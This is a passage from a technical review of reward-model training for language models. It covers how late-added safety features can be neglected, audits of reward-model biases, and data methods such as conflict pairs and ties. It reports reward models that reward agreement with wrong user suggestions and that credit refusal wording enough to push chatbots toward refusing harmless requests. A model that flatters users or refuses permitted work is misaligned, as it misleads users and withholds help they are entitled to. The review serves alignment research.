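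Much of the separation between high-reward and low-reward answers arose because Nagilla and colleagues selected and tested the features on the same answers. They also checked how the two groups differed. The high-reward answers were much longer, and 99% of them contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer ranked a high-reward answer above a low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier based on word frequencies did so about 83% of the time. Most of the separation therefore reflected whether the model had finished its answer, rather than how well it had reasoned. This autoencoder was trained on a language model, not a reward model, but the same check would be worth making for any feature that someone wants to call "safety".

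If thoroughness and danger always occur together in the sparse autoencoder's training data, the autoencoder might represent both with one feature, because its training penalizes each active feature. The list would then contain a single feature for thorough answers that identify a danger, and no calculation on the list could divide the credit between thoroughness and identifying the danger. Training the autoencoder on general text, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

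Nadaf's experiments give another reason for caution. For six combinations of preference pair and reward model, Nadaf calculated how much each layer component contributed directly to the score. Nadaf also used patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on the other answer, and recorded the change in score. The two methods ranked the components differently, with average rank correlations of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Late components dominated the direct contributions, while early ones often had larger effects when replaced, because all later components depend on them. This gap arises for features at earlier points in an ordinary reward model, but not for SARM's final features, which have no later layers to pass through.

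Even the sign of an effect can depend on the method. Nadaf found that moving one model's internal state in the direction of "confidence" raised its score, but so did moving it in the roughly opposite direction of "hedging". In a direct comparison of texts, the same model gave confident wording lower scores, though this comparison used only two pairs, so the result may be noise. The two directions could also share something unrelated to confidence or hedging, such as being typical of a fluent answer.

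### Why a detectable feature can earn no credit

Another common tool is the linear probe, the kind of decoder Hermann and Lampinen used on image networks. A probe can show that a reward model's internal state contains information about danger, but not that the model's score depends on that information.

In one of the reward models Nadaf studied, the final internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the score depends only on how far that state lies along one direction, w. If an answer that identifies a danger moves the state in a direction u, the credit for identifying the danger is proportional to w·u. When u is at right angles to w, w·u is zero, and the reward model gives this feature no credit even if a probe can detect it perfectly.

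This could plausibly happen with a late feature. The language model may already represent the danger from its earlier training on text, while blocking keeps preference training from turning w towards that representation.

A probe can also score well without detecting the feature it was trained to find. For example, a probe trained on second-round answers could reach perfect accuracy by detecting thoroughness, since the two features occur together in those answers. Testing the probe on conflict pairs would expose this.

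### A protocol for a late feature

Developers can check for neglect by scoring conflict pairs before and after adding the new data, and again with a model trained on all the data at once. Conflict pairs alone are not enough, because the difference in score between the thorough answer and the short warning is w₁ − w₂, which stays the same if both weights rise by the same amount.

It is better to write four answers to each request: thorough with a warning, thorough without one, short with a warning, and short without one. Comparing answers that differ only in the warning then estimates w₂. Doing this separately for thorough and short answers shows whether the reward model credits a warning only when it is part of a thorough answer. The linear example, with unanimous labels, gives these results:

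| Reward model | Thorough answer, no warning | Short warning | Lead of the thorough answer | Effect of adding a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the danger data | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| After the danger data | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Trained on everything at once | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The last column shows that the reward model learned about warnings from the danger data, but less than half as much as it would have if it had seen all the data together. Looking only at the thorough answer's lead would make the danger data seem to have had no effect.

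The four answers need to match in everything else, including tone and formatting. Language models can draft them, but a person should check that adding the warning did not change the rest of the answer.

Reward models can differ in the overall scale of their scores, and doubling every score has the same effect in use as halving the drift penalty β. Developers should therefore report both the raw effect of a warning and its size relative to the effect of thoroughness. Here the relative size is 13% for the model trained in two rounds and 33% for the one trained on everything at once.

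The number of requests needed depends on how much the results vary. Suppose the difference between the two models' warning effects has a standard deviation of 3 across requests. About 110 requests would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.8, as in the table, at the usual 5% significance level. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

If the warning effect is small only in the model trained in two rounds, this suggests that the training order is the cause, while a small effect in both models suggests a different cause. A probe can then help narrow down the cause. If it still detects danger in the final internal state on conflict pairs, that state contains the information but the reward model's last layer is not using it. If the probe could detect danger there before preference training but no longer can, the training has probably damaged the representation.

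## What audits of language reward models have found

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five published reward models for faults such as favouring length or flattery. Three are from Skywork's V2 series, made by applying the same training procedure to different language models, and a fourth is from the research institute AllenAI. These four ranked at or near the top of RewardBench 2. The fifth, DeBERTa, is an older model that the open-source project OpenAssistant released in 2023.

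Two of the faults were already known. Singhal and colleagues (2024) had documented a bias towards long answers, and Sharma and colleagues (2024) had found that reward models often give a higher score to an answer that agrees with the user than to a correct one.

### Length

Fein and colleagues used school maths problems to separate length from quality, because padding a correct solution doesn't make it wrong. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignored length would score the correct answer above the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer was padded.

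None of the five did. When the correct answers were concise, DeBERTa was no better than chance at scoring them above the incorrect ones, but it usually did so when they were padded. Several of the newer models instead did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

A simple correlation between length and score would not have revealed the overcorrection. On the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 for Skywork's Llama-based model, even though the Skywork model penalises padding. Longer answers probably tend to have other properties that this model rewards, and differences between prompts may also contribute. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute value of the correlation averaged only 0.10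 across the five models.

A length penalty could also hide credit for a safety feature, because a warning makes an answer longer. If a warning about chlorine gas adds 0.6 to the score and its length subtracts 0.3, the score rises by only 0.3.

### Hedging and answer order

Fein and colleagues also compared plain answers with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A hedged wrong answer is better than a plain one because it misleads the user less, but all five models significantly favoured the plain one. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

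Another test added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. Ideally, a reward model would favour high confidence only when the answer is correct. The rank correlation between the confidence level a model favoured and the answer's correctness was 0.35 for the best model and almost exactly zero for DeBERTa.

Every model favoured some positions over others in multiple-choice questions, by between 2% and 28%, although the order of the options should not matter.

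### Agreeing with the user

To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct option highest without a suggestion. An ideal reward model would still score that option highest, whatever the user suggested.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
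|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right and wrong suggestions, so correctness seems to have had little influence once the user suggested an answer. It also rejected 40% of the correct suggestions, although it had chosen those same answers when the user suggested nothing. Some of its agreement with wrong suggestions may therefore come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt rather than from flattery.

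The AllenAI model and the Llama-based Skywork model both started from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but the AllenAI model agreed with wrong suggestions almost twice as often. The difference probably comes from their preference training. Size may matter too, since the smaller of the two Qwen-based models agreed with wrong suggestions far more often than the larger one.

A reward model's preference for agreement with users is hard to remove because users are often right, so agreement is a useful clue to correctness as well as a source of error. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, hedging and order with a simple correction to the model's internal state. When the same correction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also harmed agreement with correct ones or brought other trade-offs.

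### The styles of particular chatbots

A reward model may also give an answer credit for sounding like a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this on 4,800 answers, using ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each language model, they calculated how much more probable an answer was under that model than it typically was under the others, and correlated this difference with the reward model's score.

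The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, or about 1% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. These figures are harder to interpret than those for hedging because nobody rewrote an answer in another model's style while keeping its content, so a language model whose typical answers are better would also produce a positive correlation.

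Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that what a reward model learns also depends on which chatbot wrote the answers in its training data. They used two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with answers from 21 chatbots, and Community has 137,000 pairs, with answers from only one.

For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models from the same small Llama model, leaving out different users each time. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and held out from the other five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models give to the user's choice, minus the average for the other five. Averages of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give a score of 0.5.

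They then trained another small network to predict these probabilities from features of the pairs, and used Shapley values to measure the influence of each group of features. The table gives the average size of that influence for PRISM.

| Group of features | On training pairs | On held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| How strongly the user preferred the answer | 0.35 | 0.11 |
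| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Specific behaviours, such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Flattery | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The reward models ranked the 21 chatbots in nearly the same order as users did. They had especially hard a time predicting held-out pairs in which the user preferred an answer from a less popular chatbot. Within PRISM, a good chatbot's style is a reasonable clue to quality, but it is useless when every answer comes from the same chatbot and misleading when a good chatbot makes a mistake.

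Length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models apply a general rule favouring longer answers and memorise the training pairs that break it. If a developer adds a few safety pairs in which a short warning beats a long answer, the reward model might memorise those pairs and still favour long answers elsewhere.

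But the training procedure probably exaggerated this effect. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one. They also used conditional Shapley values, which can credit features that a model doesn't use. They describe their results as associations rather than causes.

In Community, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. A user's background is the same for both answers in a pair, so it can't directly contribute to the margin between their scores. The reward models may have learned preferences typical of first-round users that second-round users did not share.

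### Refusal wording in a safety benchmark

The same experiments suggest that refusals are hard for reward models trained on general conversation. Their predictions were better when the preferred answer complied with the request and much worse when it refused. Disclaimers followed a similar pattern in PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models generalise to compliance but have to memorise refusals.

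In data collected to test safety, the preferred response is usually a refusal. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated search for surface patterns that predict a label. A language model proposes patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether a text contains "sorry". The search uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict the label in one part of the data and again in another.

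In the safety part of RewardBench 2, an answer with apologetic language was the preferred one 89% of the time. The odds ratio was 25.5, so an answer without such language must have been the preferred one about 24% of the time.

The highest odds ratio was 161, for a refusal phrase in answer to a request for personal information. (The paper's discussion attributes this figure to apologetic refusals in general, but its full list of patterns gives it for this combination.) The benchmark preferred 100% of such answers, after rounding. With no exceptions, the true odds ratio is infinite, and any finite estimate depends mainly on the number of examples. The 161 therefore shows that the benchmark almost always preferred these answers, not that the pattern matters six times as much as an apology.

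A reward model could thus do well on much of this test by detecting refusal wording, without recognising any danger. Other parts of RewardBench 2 have their own patterns. In the Focus part, answers of more than 300 words were usually the rejected ones (odds ratio 6.4). If developers choose reward models by benchmark score, such patterns could favour models with the length penalty that Fein and colleagues found.

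However, none of this shows that any particular reward model relies on refusal wording. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on these patterns, and their other experiments show that a pattern can predict the label without a model relying on it much. In two collections of film reviews, words such as "superb" and "terrible" predicted the label with an average odds ratio of about 5. When the researchers edited such words out but preserved the review's overall opinion, a trained classifier's predictions hardly changed for any of the 13 patterns tested. The classifier presumably used the rest of the review.

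They also tested two networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another. One network relied on nine of the ten patterns the search found, and the other on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio had no clear effect on either network. But that test used only 27 edited examples, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

Refusal wording also gives some information about whether a response is safe. When someone asks for a stranger's home address, the safe behaviour is to decline, and most ways of declining use words like "can't" or "sorry". The wording is a poor guide when a refusal is unnecessary, or when a safe answer doesn't refuse.

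### Separating refusal from recognition of danger

Suppose every safety pair in the training data has a dangerous request, and labellers prefer an apologetic refusal that names the danger to a complete but unsafe answer. Refusal wording and recognition of the danger then always occur together. Suppose earlier training also taught the reward model to give any complete answer a credit of 2. If the two safety features earn a total credit of 5, the margin on each safety pair is 5 − 2 = 3, and the reward model assigns the labellers' choice a probability of 95%.

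The safety pairs don't determine how the credit of 5 is divided between refusal wording and recognition of the danger. Under the squared-size rule, if refusal wording moves the internal state three times as far as recognition of the danger does, it gets nine tenths of the credit. Two new pairs of answers would show the actual split.

In the first pair, someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. One answer explains how, and the other politely refuses. In the second, someone wants to clean mouldy tiles with bleach and vinegar. One answer says, without apology, to use only the bleach because the mixture gives off chlorine gas, and gives complete instructions for doing so. The other gives equally complete instructions for mixing the two.

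| Credit for refusal wording | Credit for recognising the danger | Chance of preferring the refusal to the helpful answer | Chance of preferring the safe cleaning advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 92% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 62% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 18% | 99% |

The reward model in the top row would push a chatbot towards refusing harmless requests while doing little to discourage dangerous advice. Even the model in the middle row scores the unnecessary refusal higher, because its training data included no comparisons in which a refusal was the rejected response.

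If the top model gives some of the credit meant for refusals to the apology itself, it could make the worse mistake of rewarding an answer that begins "I'm sorry to hear about the mould" and then recommends mixing the two liquids.

A real reward model may behave quite differently, because most developers also train on ordinary conversations in which helpful answers beat refusals. These pairs lower the credit for refusal wording, so more of the reward margin on dangerous requests has to come from recognizing the danger. Results from Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that, without enough safety data, a reward model can make the opposite error and undervalue refusals that users wanted.

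In refusal data, unlike in the original bleach example, thoroughness may also conflict with safety. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, answers with at least eight line breaks were more likely to be the rejected ones, perhaps because dangerous answers often consist of detailed steps. A reward model that has learned to favour thoroughness would get many of these pairs wrong, so it would be unlikely to neglect the safety feature.

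### Safety features inside a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in a reward model's internal activity. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs, and then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activity three quarters of the way through its layers. For each of the 16,384 features it learned, they calculated

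$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activity on preferred and rejected answers, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. They showed the features with the largest positive or negative scores to GPT-4o, a language model, which rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The 32 features used in the experiments all had the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

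The names of these features can still mislead. The top-ranked feature had a score of +0.59, meaning it was more active on the preferred answers, which are usually the safe ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as detecting content that engages in or promotes harm. This mismatch may arise because the feature responds to any mention of harm, including in a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request.

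Shi and colleagues then used the features to find the pairs that most affected what the reward model learned about safety. They ranked the pairs by how much more strongly the preferred answer activated the safe features than the rejected answer did. They then reversed the labels on the top pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of the original RewardBench after they reversed 5% of the labels.

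| How they chose the pairs to reverse | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| By the reward model's scores | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. Part of the reason may be that a pair produces a very large error when it contradicts what a reward model has otherwise learned. At a margin of 4, reversing a correctly labelled pair raises its error from 0.02 to 0.98. The result is mildly encouraging for developers who want to add a safety feature late, because it suggests that a few hundred well-chosen pairs can change a reward model a great deal.

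Removing bad pairs had a much smaller effect. When Shi and colleagues dropped the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety ranking, safety accuracy rose to 94.2% in the smaller model and 96.5% in the larger one. Dropping 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Random removal results varied by almost two points in the smaller model, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

As with SARM's safety feature, these experiments don't show whether the selected features detect danger or refusal wording. Shi and colleagues give refusal of harmful requests as a typical example of what the safe features detect. Reversing the labels on the clearest refusals would probably damage safety accuracy whichever of the two the features detect. GPT-4o's ratings don't settle the question, because a feature that detects refusal phrases would also seem relevant to safety.

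### Before and after the safety data

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, compared two small OpenAssistant reward models built on DeBERTa. The developers had trained one on three datasets about tasks such as summarising and following instructions, and the other on the same datasets plus hh-rlhf, a set of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic.

GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer for 19 features, and the researchers regressed the reward models' scores on these labels, correcting for differences between prompts. They call each resulting weight a "feature imprint". The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without the hh-rlhf safety data and 2.09 in the model trained with it, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Other things being equal, the first model therefore scored harmful answers higher than harmless ones, and adding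 the safety data reversed this.

In this case, a reward model did not neglect a safety feature. But the feature was not redundant, because the first model favoured harmful answers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adding the safety data late, because neither model trained on the same four datasets in a different order.

Revel and colleagues also measured "alignment resistance", their term for the share of pairs on which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. It fell from 43% to 26% with the safety data. Even so, on 8% of all pairs, the first model ranked the answers correctly and the second did not.

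Bad labels may explain some of the remaining disagreement. GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its ratings agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both misranked. The reward models may sometimes have been right when the human label was wrong, although they and GPT-4 Turbo could also make the same mistakes.

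Tone had a smaller effect. When Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The reward model was more likely to go wrong when the preferred answer became less positive or the rejected one became more positive.

### Several explanations for one low weight

Suppose an audit finds that adding a warning raises a reward model's score by only about 0.6. In the linear model, at least four different training histories would give this result. The table uses the same units of training as the earlier bleach example.

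| Cause | Training that gives a weight of about 0.6 | Test that would reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Labellers prefer the answer with the warning only 65% of the time | Ask more careful labellers to judge the same pairs |
| Too little data | The warning is the only difference, labellers always prefer it, and its pairs get 1.4 units of training instead of 58 | Add more pairs of the same kind |
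| Correlation | The warning always occurs with a feature three times its size, and both train together for 58 units | Add pairs that differ only in the warning |
| Late arrival | Thoroughness trains alone for 58 units, then both features train together for 58 more | Train a new model on the same pairs in shuffled order |

Distinguishing these causes requires the training data, and testing for late arrival also requires at least one new training run. Verhoeven et al. and Shi et al. retrained their reward models, but they changed which pairs or labels they used for training, not when a feature first appeared. The low weights in these audits are therefore consistent with neglect of late features, but are not evidence for it.

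## Changing the data so that the new feature has something to explain

Suppose the first round of labelling leaves the reward model with a weight of 4 on thoroughness and 0 on identifying a danger. In the second round, both features favour the same answer in 99% of pairs. The other 1% are conflict pairs, in which labellers always prefer a short warning to a thorough answer without one.

On an agreeing pair the margin is 4 and the error is 0.018. On a conflict pair the margin is −4 and the error is 0.982, about 55 times as large. The first update to the new weight is proportional to

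$$0.99 \times 0.018 + 0.01 \times 0.982 \approx 0.0178 + 0.0098$$

so the conflict pairs supply about 36% of it, despite being only 1% of the data.

An agreeing pair raises both weights by the same amount, so it changes only their sum. A conflict pair raises the new weight and lowers the old one by the same amount, so it changes only the difference between them. The table shows the weights after 58 units of second-round training with different shares of conflict pairs. The weights are also the scores of the two answers in a conflict pair.

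| Share of conflict pairs | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on identifying the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With 1% conflict pairs, the short warning would need about 250 units of training to match the thorough answer's reward, but with 4.3% it does so within the 58 units.

Collecting more agreeing pairs does little, because they never narrow the gap. They can even make the old feature stronger in the long run. Without a penalty on large weights, the old weight approaches half the natural logarithm of the ratio of agreeing to conflict pairs, while the new weight keeps growing. That limit is about 2.3 at a ratio of 99 to 1 and about 3.5 at 999 to 1.

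### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Developers can separate correlated features without collecting new answers or human labels. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, combined each prompt with answers written for other prompts and labelled the new pairs by rule. If only one answer was written for the prompt, it wins, even if labellers had rejected it in the original pair. If neither was, the pair is a tie. An answer moved to another prompt keeps its length, layout and stock phrases but is no longer useful. These surface properties therefore become about as common among losing answers as among winning ones.

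Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and made up to 14 new pairs from each. They took a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was wrong by at least 0.2. With the original pairs, this made 2.4 million. They then trained Gemma-2-9b-it, an open language model from Google, to read two answers together and give the probability that one is better, whereas the reward models described so far score each answer separately. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 78.5% to 83.9% on the safety part but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

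Most of the benefit came from pairs with one off-topic answer, and the ties contributed little. When Liu and colleagues used their reward model to train a chatbot, its win rate after correcting for length was 52.5% with the ties and 51.7% without them, compared with 33.5% with the ordinary reward model.

Recombining answers with different questions can teach the reward model that headings don't matter in themselves, but it doesn't separate a safety feature added late from another relevant feature, such as thoroughness. When an answer about cleaning tiles is paired with a question about bicycle chains, its thoroughness and its safety warning both become irrelevant, and the two still occur together.

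The labelling rule can also be wrong for dangerous requests. It would score instructions for mixing bleach and vinegar above a harmless answer about something else, because the instructions are on topic. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected answers are still acceptable, which is reasonable for most prompts but not for dangerous ones.

### Changing one real reason at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, build pairs that differ in one real reason for the preference. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

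1. A language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer to a particular prompt, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one of those qualities, or the preferred answer to make one worse. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version wins.
3. The researchers put pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and label them as ties.
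4. They discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

If the list for the bleach request included "identifies hazards", step 2 would produce two versions of one answer, with and without the sentence about chlorine gas. The two would be almost equally thorough, so the old weight would add almost nothing to the margin and the error would start near 0.5. Step 4 would keep this pair because a reward model that neglects warnings would score the two versions about equally.

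A pair that differs only in the warning raises the new weight without lowering the old one, so it closes the gap more slowly than a conflict pair. If 1% of the second-round pairs differ only in the warning, the thorough answer's lead in a conflict pair falls from 4.0 to about 3.8 after 58 units, compared with 2.9 if the same number are conflict pairs. Even if half the pairs differ only in the warning, the thorough answer still scores 4.1 against 3.3 for the short answer with the warning. A developer using Crome could also pair the short answer that has the warning with the thorough one that lacks it, since the same rewriting step can produce both.

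Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new answers. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the models that score each answer separately, all based on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| With RRM's pairs | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
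| With Crome's pairs | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

The largest gain was in safety. This gain alone doesn't show that the model recognises danger better, because the audits showed that a reward model can do well on some safety benchmarks by detecting refusal wording. A further test makes that explanation less likely. The researchers had a language model write several answers to each request and used the pairwise version of the Crome model to choose the best. This reduced successful attacks on a set of harmful requests by up to 2.7 percentage points compared with the other reward models, while the refusal rate on harmless requests stayed about the same.

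The most relevant result for conflict pairs comes from 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The pairwise version of Crome was right on 83.2% of them, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for a model trained on the original data. Crome was not set up to target length. It seems to have reduced the credit for length by strengthening the competing reasons and adding ties.

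Some of the benefit depends on the model that writes the new answers. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote them, the pairwise version averaged 85.2% on RewardBench instead of 87.8%. Srivastava and colleagues argue that Crome does more than copy the writing model's judgement, because the trained reward models beat both writing models on RewardBench by two to three points. This is good evidence against pure copying, but a reward model could surpass the writing model and still depend heavily on its judgement, especially when it also learns from UltraFeedback.

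Crome also outperformed RRM when the researchers gave RRM 25% or 50% more data to match the resources used for Crome's rewrites, so those extra resources don't explain Crome's advantage.

### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate length from content. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the content, for example by adding filler or removing repetition. Others changed the content at the same length, for example by dropping details or substituting wrong information.

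Kim and colleagues looked for length bias by changing an answer's length while keeping its content. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. If A is cut to B's length without losing content and the model then scores B higher, they conclude that length decided the original comparison. They classed 47% of the pairs as biased, based on how often such rewrites reversed the ranking. They then trained on the reversed comparisons, along with pairs of equal length in which the original beats a version with worse content. The final set contained about 412,000 pairs.

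An existing reward model with 3 billion parameters was 24.9% accurate on Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people preferred the much shorter answer. Full retraining on the new pairs raised its accuracy to 49.3%. A second model, trained on the new pairs without any earlier preference training, reached 50.8%.

Those figures are close to chance. The training removed a strong preference for the wrong answer, but on these pairs the reward model did not learn to recognise the right one. Its average on the original RewardBench also stayed near 50%, moving from 48.6% to 50.6%. The labels may be part of the reason. In the reversed comparisons, a reward model's own change of ranking determines the winner, and nobody checks whether B is actually better than A. The ranking may have changed only because the reward model scored the rewrite poorly.

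The chatbot trained on the corrected reward model still did better than the one trained on the original. Its win rate against Llama 2, adjusted for length, was 37.2% compared with 19.0%, and its answers were about half as long. Removing a bad incentive may be enough to improve a policy, even if the reward model gains little ability to judge content.

### Why a tie changes only some weights

A tie gives the training method an example of a feature that shouldn't count. For instance, two answers might identify the same danger in the same detail, but only one includes an apology. They have equal merit, so a coin toss decides which one to mark as preferred. The answers are the same on every feature that should count, so this pair can change only the weight on the apology.

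Let m be the difference between the two scores. If the apologetic answer wins the toss, the error is 1 − σ(m) and the weight rises. If the other wins, the error is σ(m) and it falls. Averaged over the toss, the update is proportional to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(m)-\sigma(-m)\right] d = -\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

where d is the difference on the spurious feature. At m = 0 the two possibilities cancel and the average update is zero, since the reward model is already indifferent. At m = 0.5 the factor is 0.12, at m = 2 it is 0.38, and it never exceeds 0.5. A tie therefore carries neither the mean bias nor the leakage that gave the spurious feature its weight.

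Ties help a neglected feature indirectly, by reducing the credit given to a feature correlated with it. In the earlier refusal example, refusal wording had a credit of 4.5, recognising the danger had only 0.5, and the margin on each safety pair was 3. If ties cut the credit for wording to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the margin would fall to −1 and the error on each safety pair would rise from 0.05 to 0.73. Giving more credit to recognising the danger could then reduce much of that error.

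But ties are unsuitable when the old feature is a good reason to prefer an answer. A thorough answer is better than a cursory one, so labelling a pair that differs in thoroughness as a tie would teach the reward model that the two are equally good. Conflict pairs avoid this problem because their labels show which of two good reasons should take priority when they favour different answers.

The ties in Crome and RRM are less pure, because two answers written for other prompts can differ in much more than style. If the user asks about a play, an answer that gives dangerous instructions is still harmful, yet both methods would label it as equal to any other off-topic answer.

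### Choosing the ties

If a tie has no effect when the reward model scores both responses equally, developers can save computation by choosing ties where the scores differ widely. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate how much each tie should reduce a linear model's reliance on spurious features. The calculation accounts for how the other weights readjust, and it shows that some ties increase overall reliance. In simulations, it correctly predicted whether reliance would rise or fall for 99.8% of ties.

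That calculation takes a lot of compute for a language model, so they also propose ranking ties by the absolute value of the margin m. Under their assumptions, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 4 has about eight times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 1. RRM's filter similarly keeps a tie only if the model's probability is at least 0.2 away from one half, which means an absolute margin of at least about 0.85.

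Moya and colleagues tested the ranking on the hotel and emoji tasks, using DPO rather than a separate reward model. They added 500 ties to 5,000 ordinary pairs and measured accuracy on pairs that reversed the spurious pattern. On hotels, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 30.5% with no ties, 74.6% with random ties and 92.1% with the ties that had the largest margins. On emojis, it scored 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with the largest-margin ties. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, accuracy was also higher with the largest-margin ties than with random ones, at 62.6% against 27.2% on hotels and 71.1% against 63.4% on emojis.

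Accuracy on reversed pairs can rise just because the model has started to rely on the spurious feature in the opposite direction. Moya and colleagues therefore also tested pairs in which the spurious features carried no information. Llama's accuracy rose there too, to 92.9% on hotels and 81.3% on emojis, compared with 85.7% and 77.5% for random ties.

Using all 2,000 available ties lowered accuracy on emoji pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model stopped relying on a clue that worked for those pairs.

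### What someone has to know first

RRM requires no knowledge of the features, because its labels depend only on which prompt each answer was written for. But Moya and colleagues need to know which attribute is spurious before they can change it, and they say that building useful ties without that knowledge is an open problem. Crome doesn't require a list of spurious features, but its list of real reasons for preferring an answer must include the neglected feature. This is a problem for features added late, since often nobody had thought to list them earlier.

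Rewriting answers also introduces new correlations. Adding a warning makes an answer longer, as it did in the method that measures features by rewriting. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in the preprint of their Crome paper, where length changes along with clarity. To cancel such side effects, they also pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie.

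A reward model could also learn to penalise the style of the model that wrote the rejected responses instead of their bad content. In every equal-length pair that Kim and colleagues used, the original is preferred and GPT-4o-mini wrote the rejected response. Crome is less exposed to this problem because its rewrites are preferred when they improve an answer and rejected when they damage one. Automatic checks may not catch the problem. Kim and colleagues' filter kept about 99% of the rewrites, so either the rewrites were excellent or the filter was lenient.

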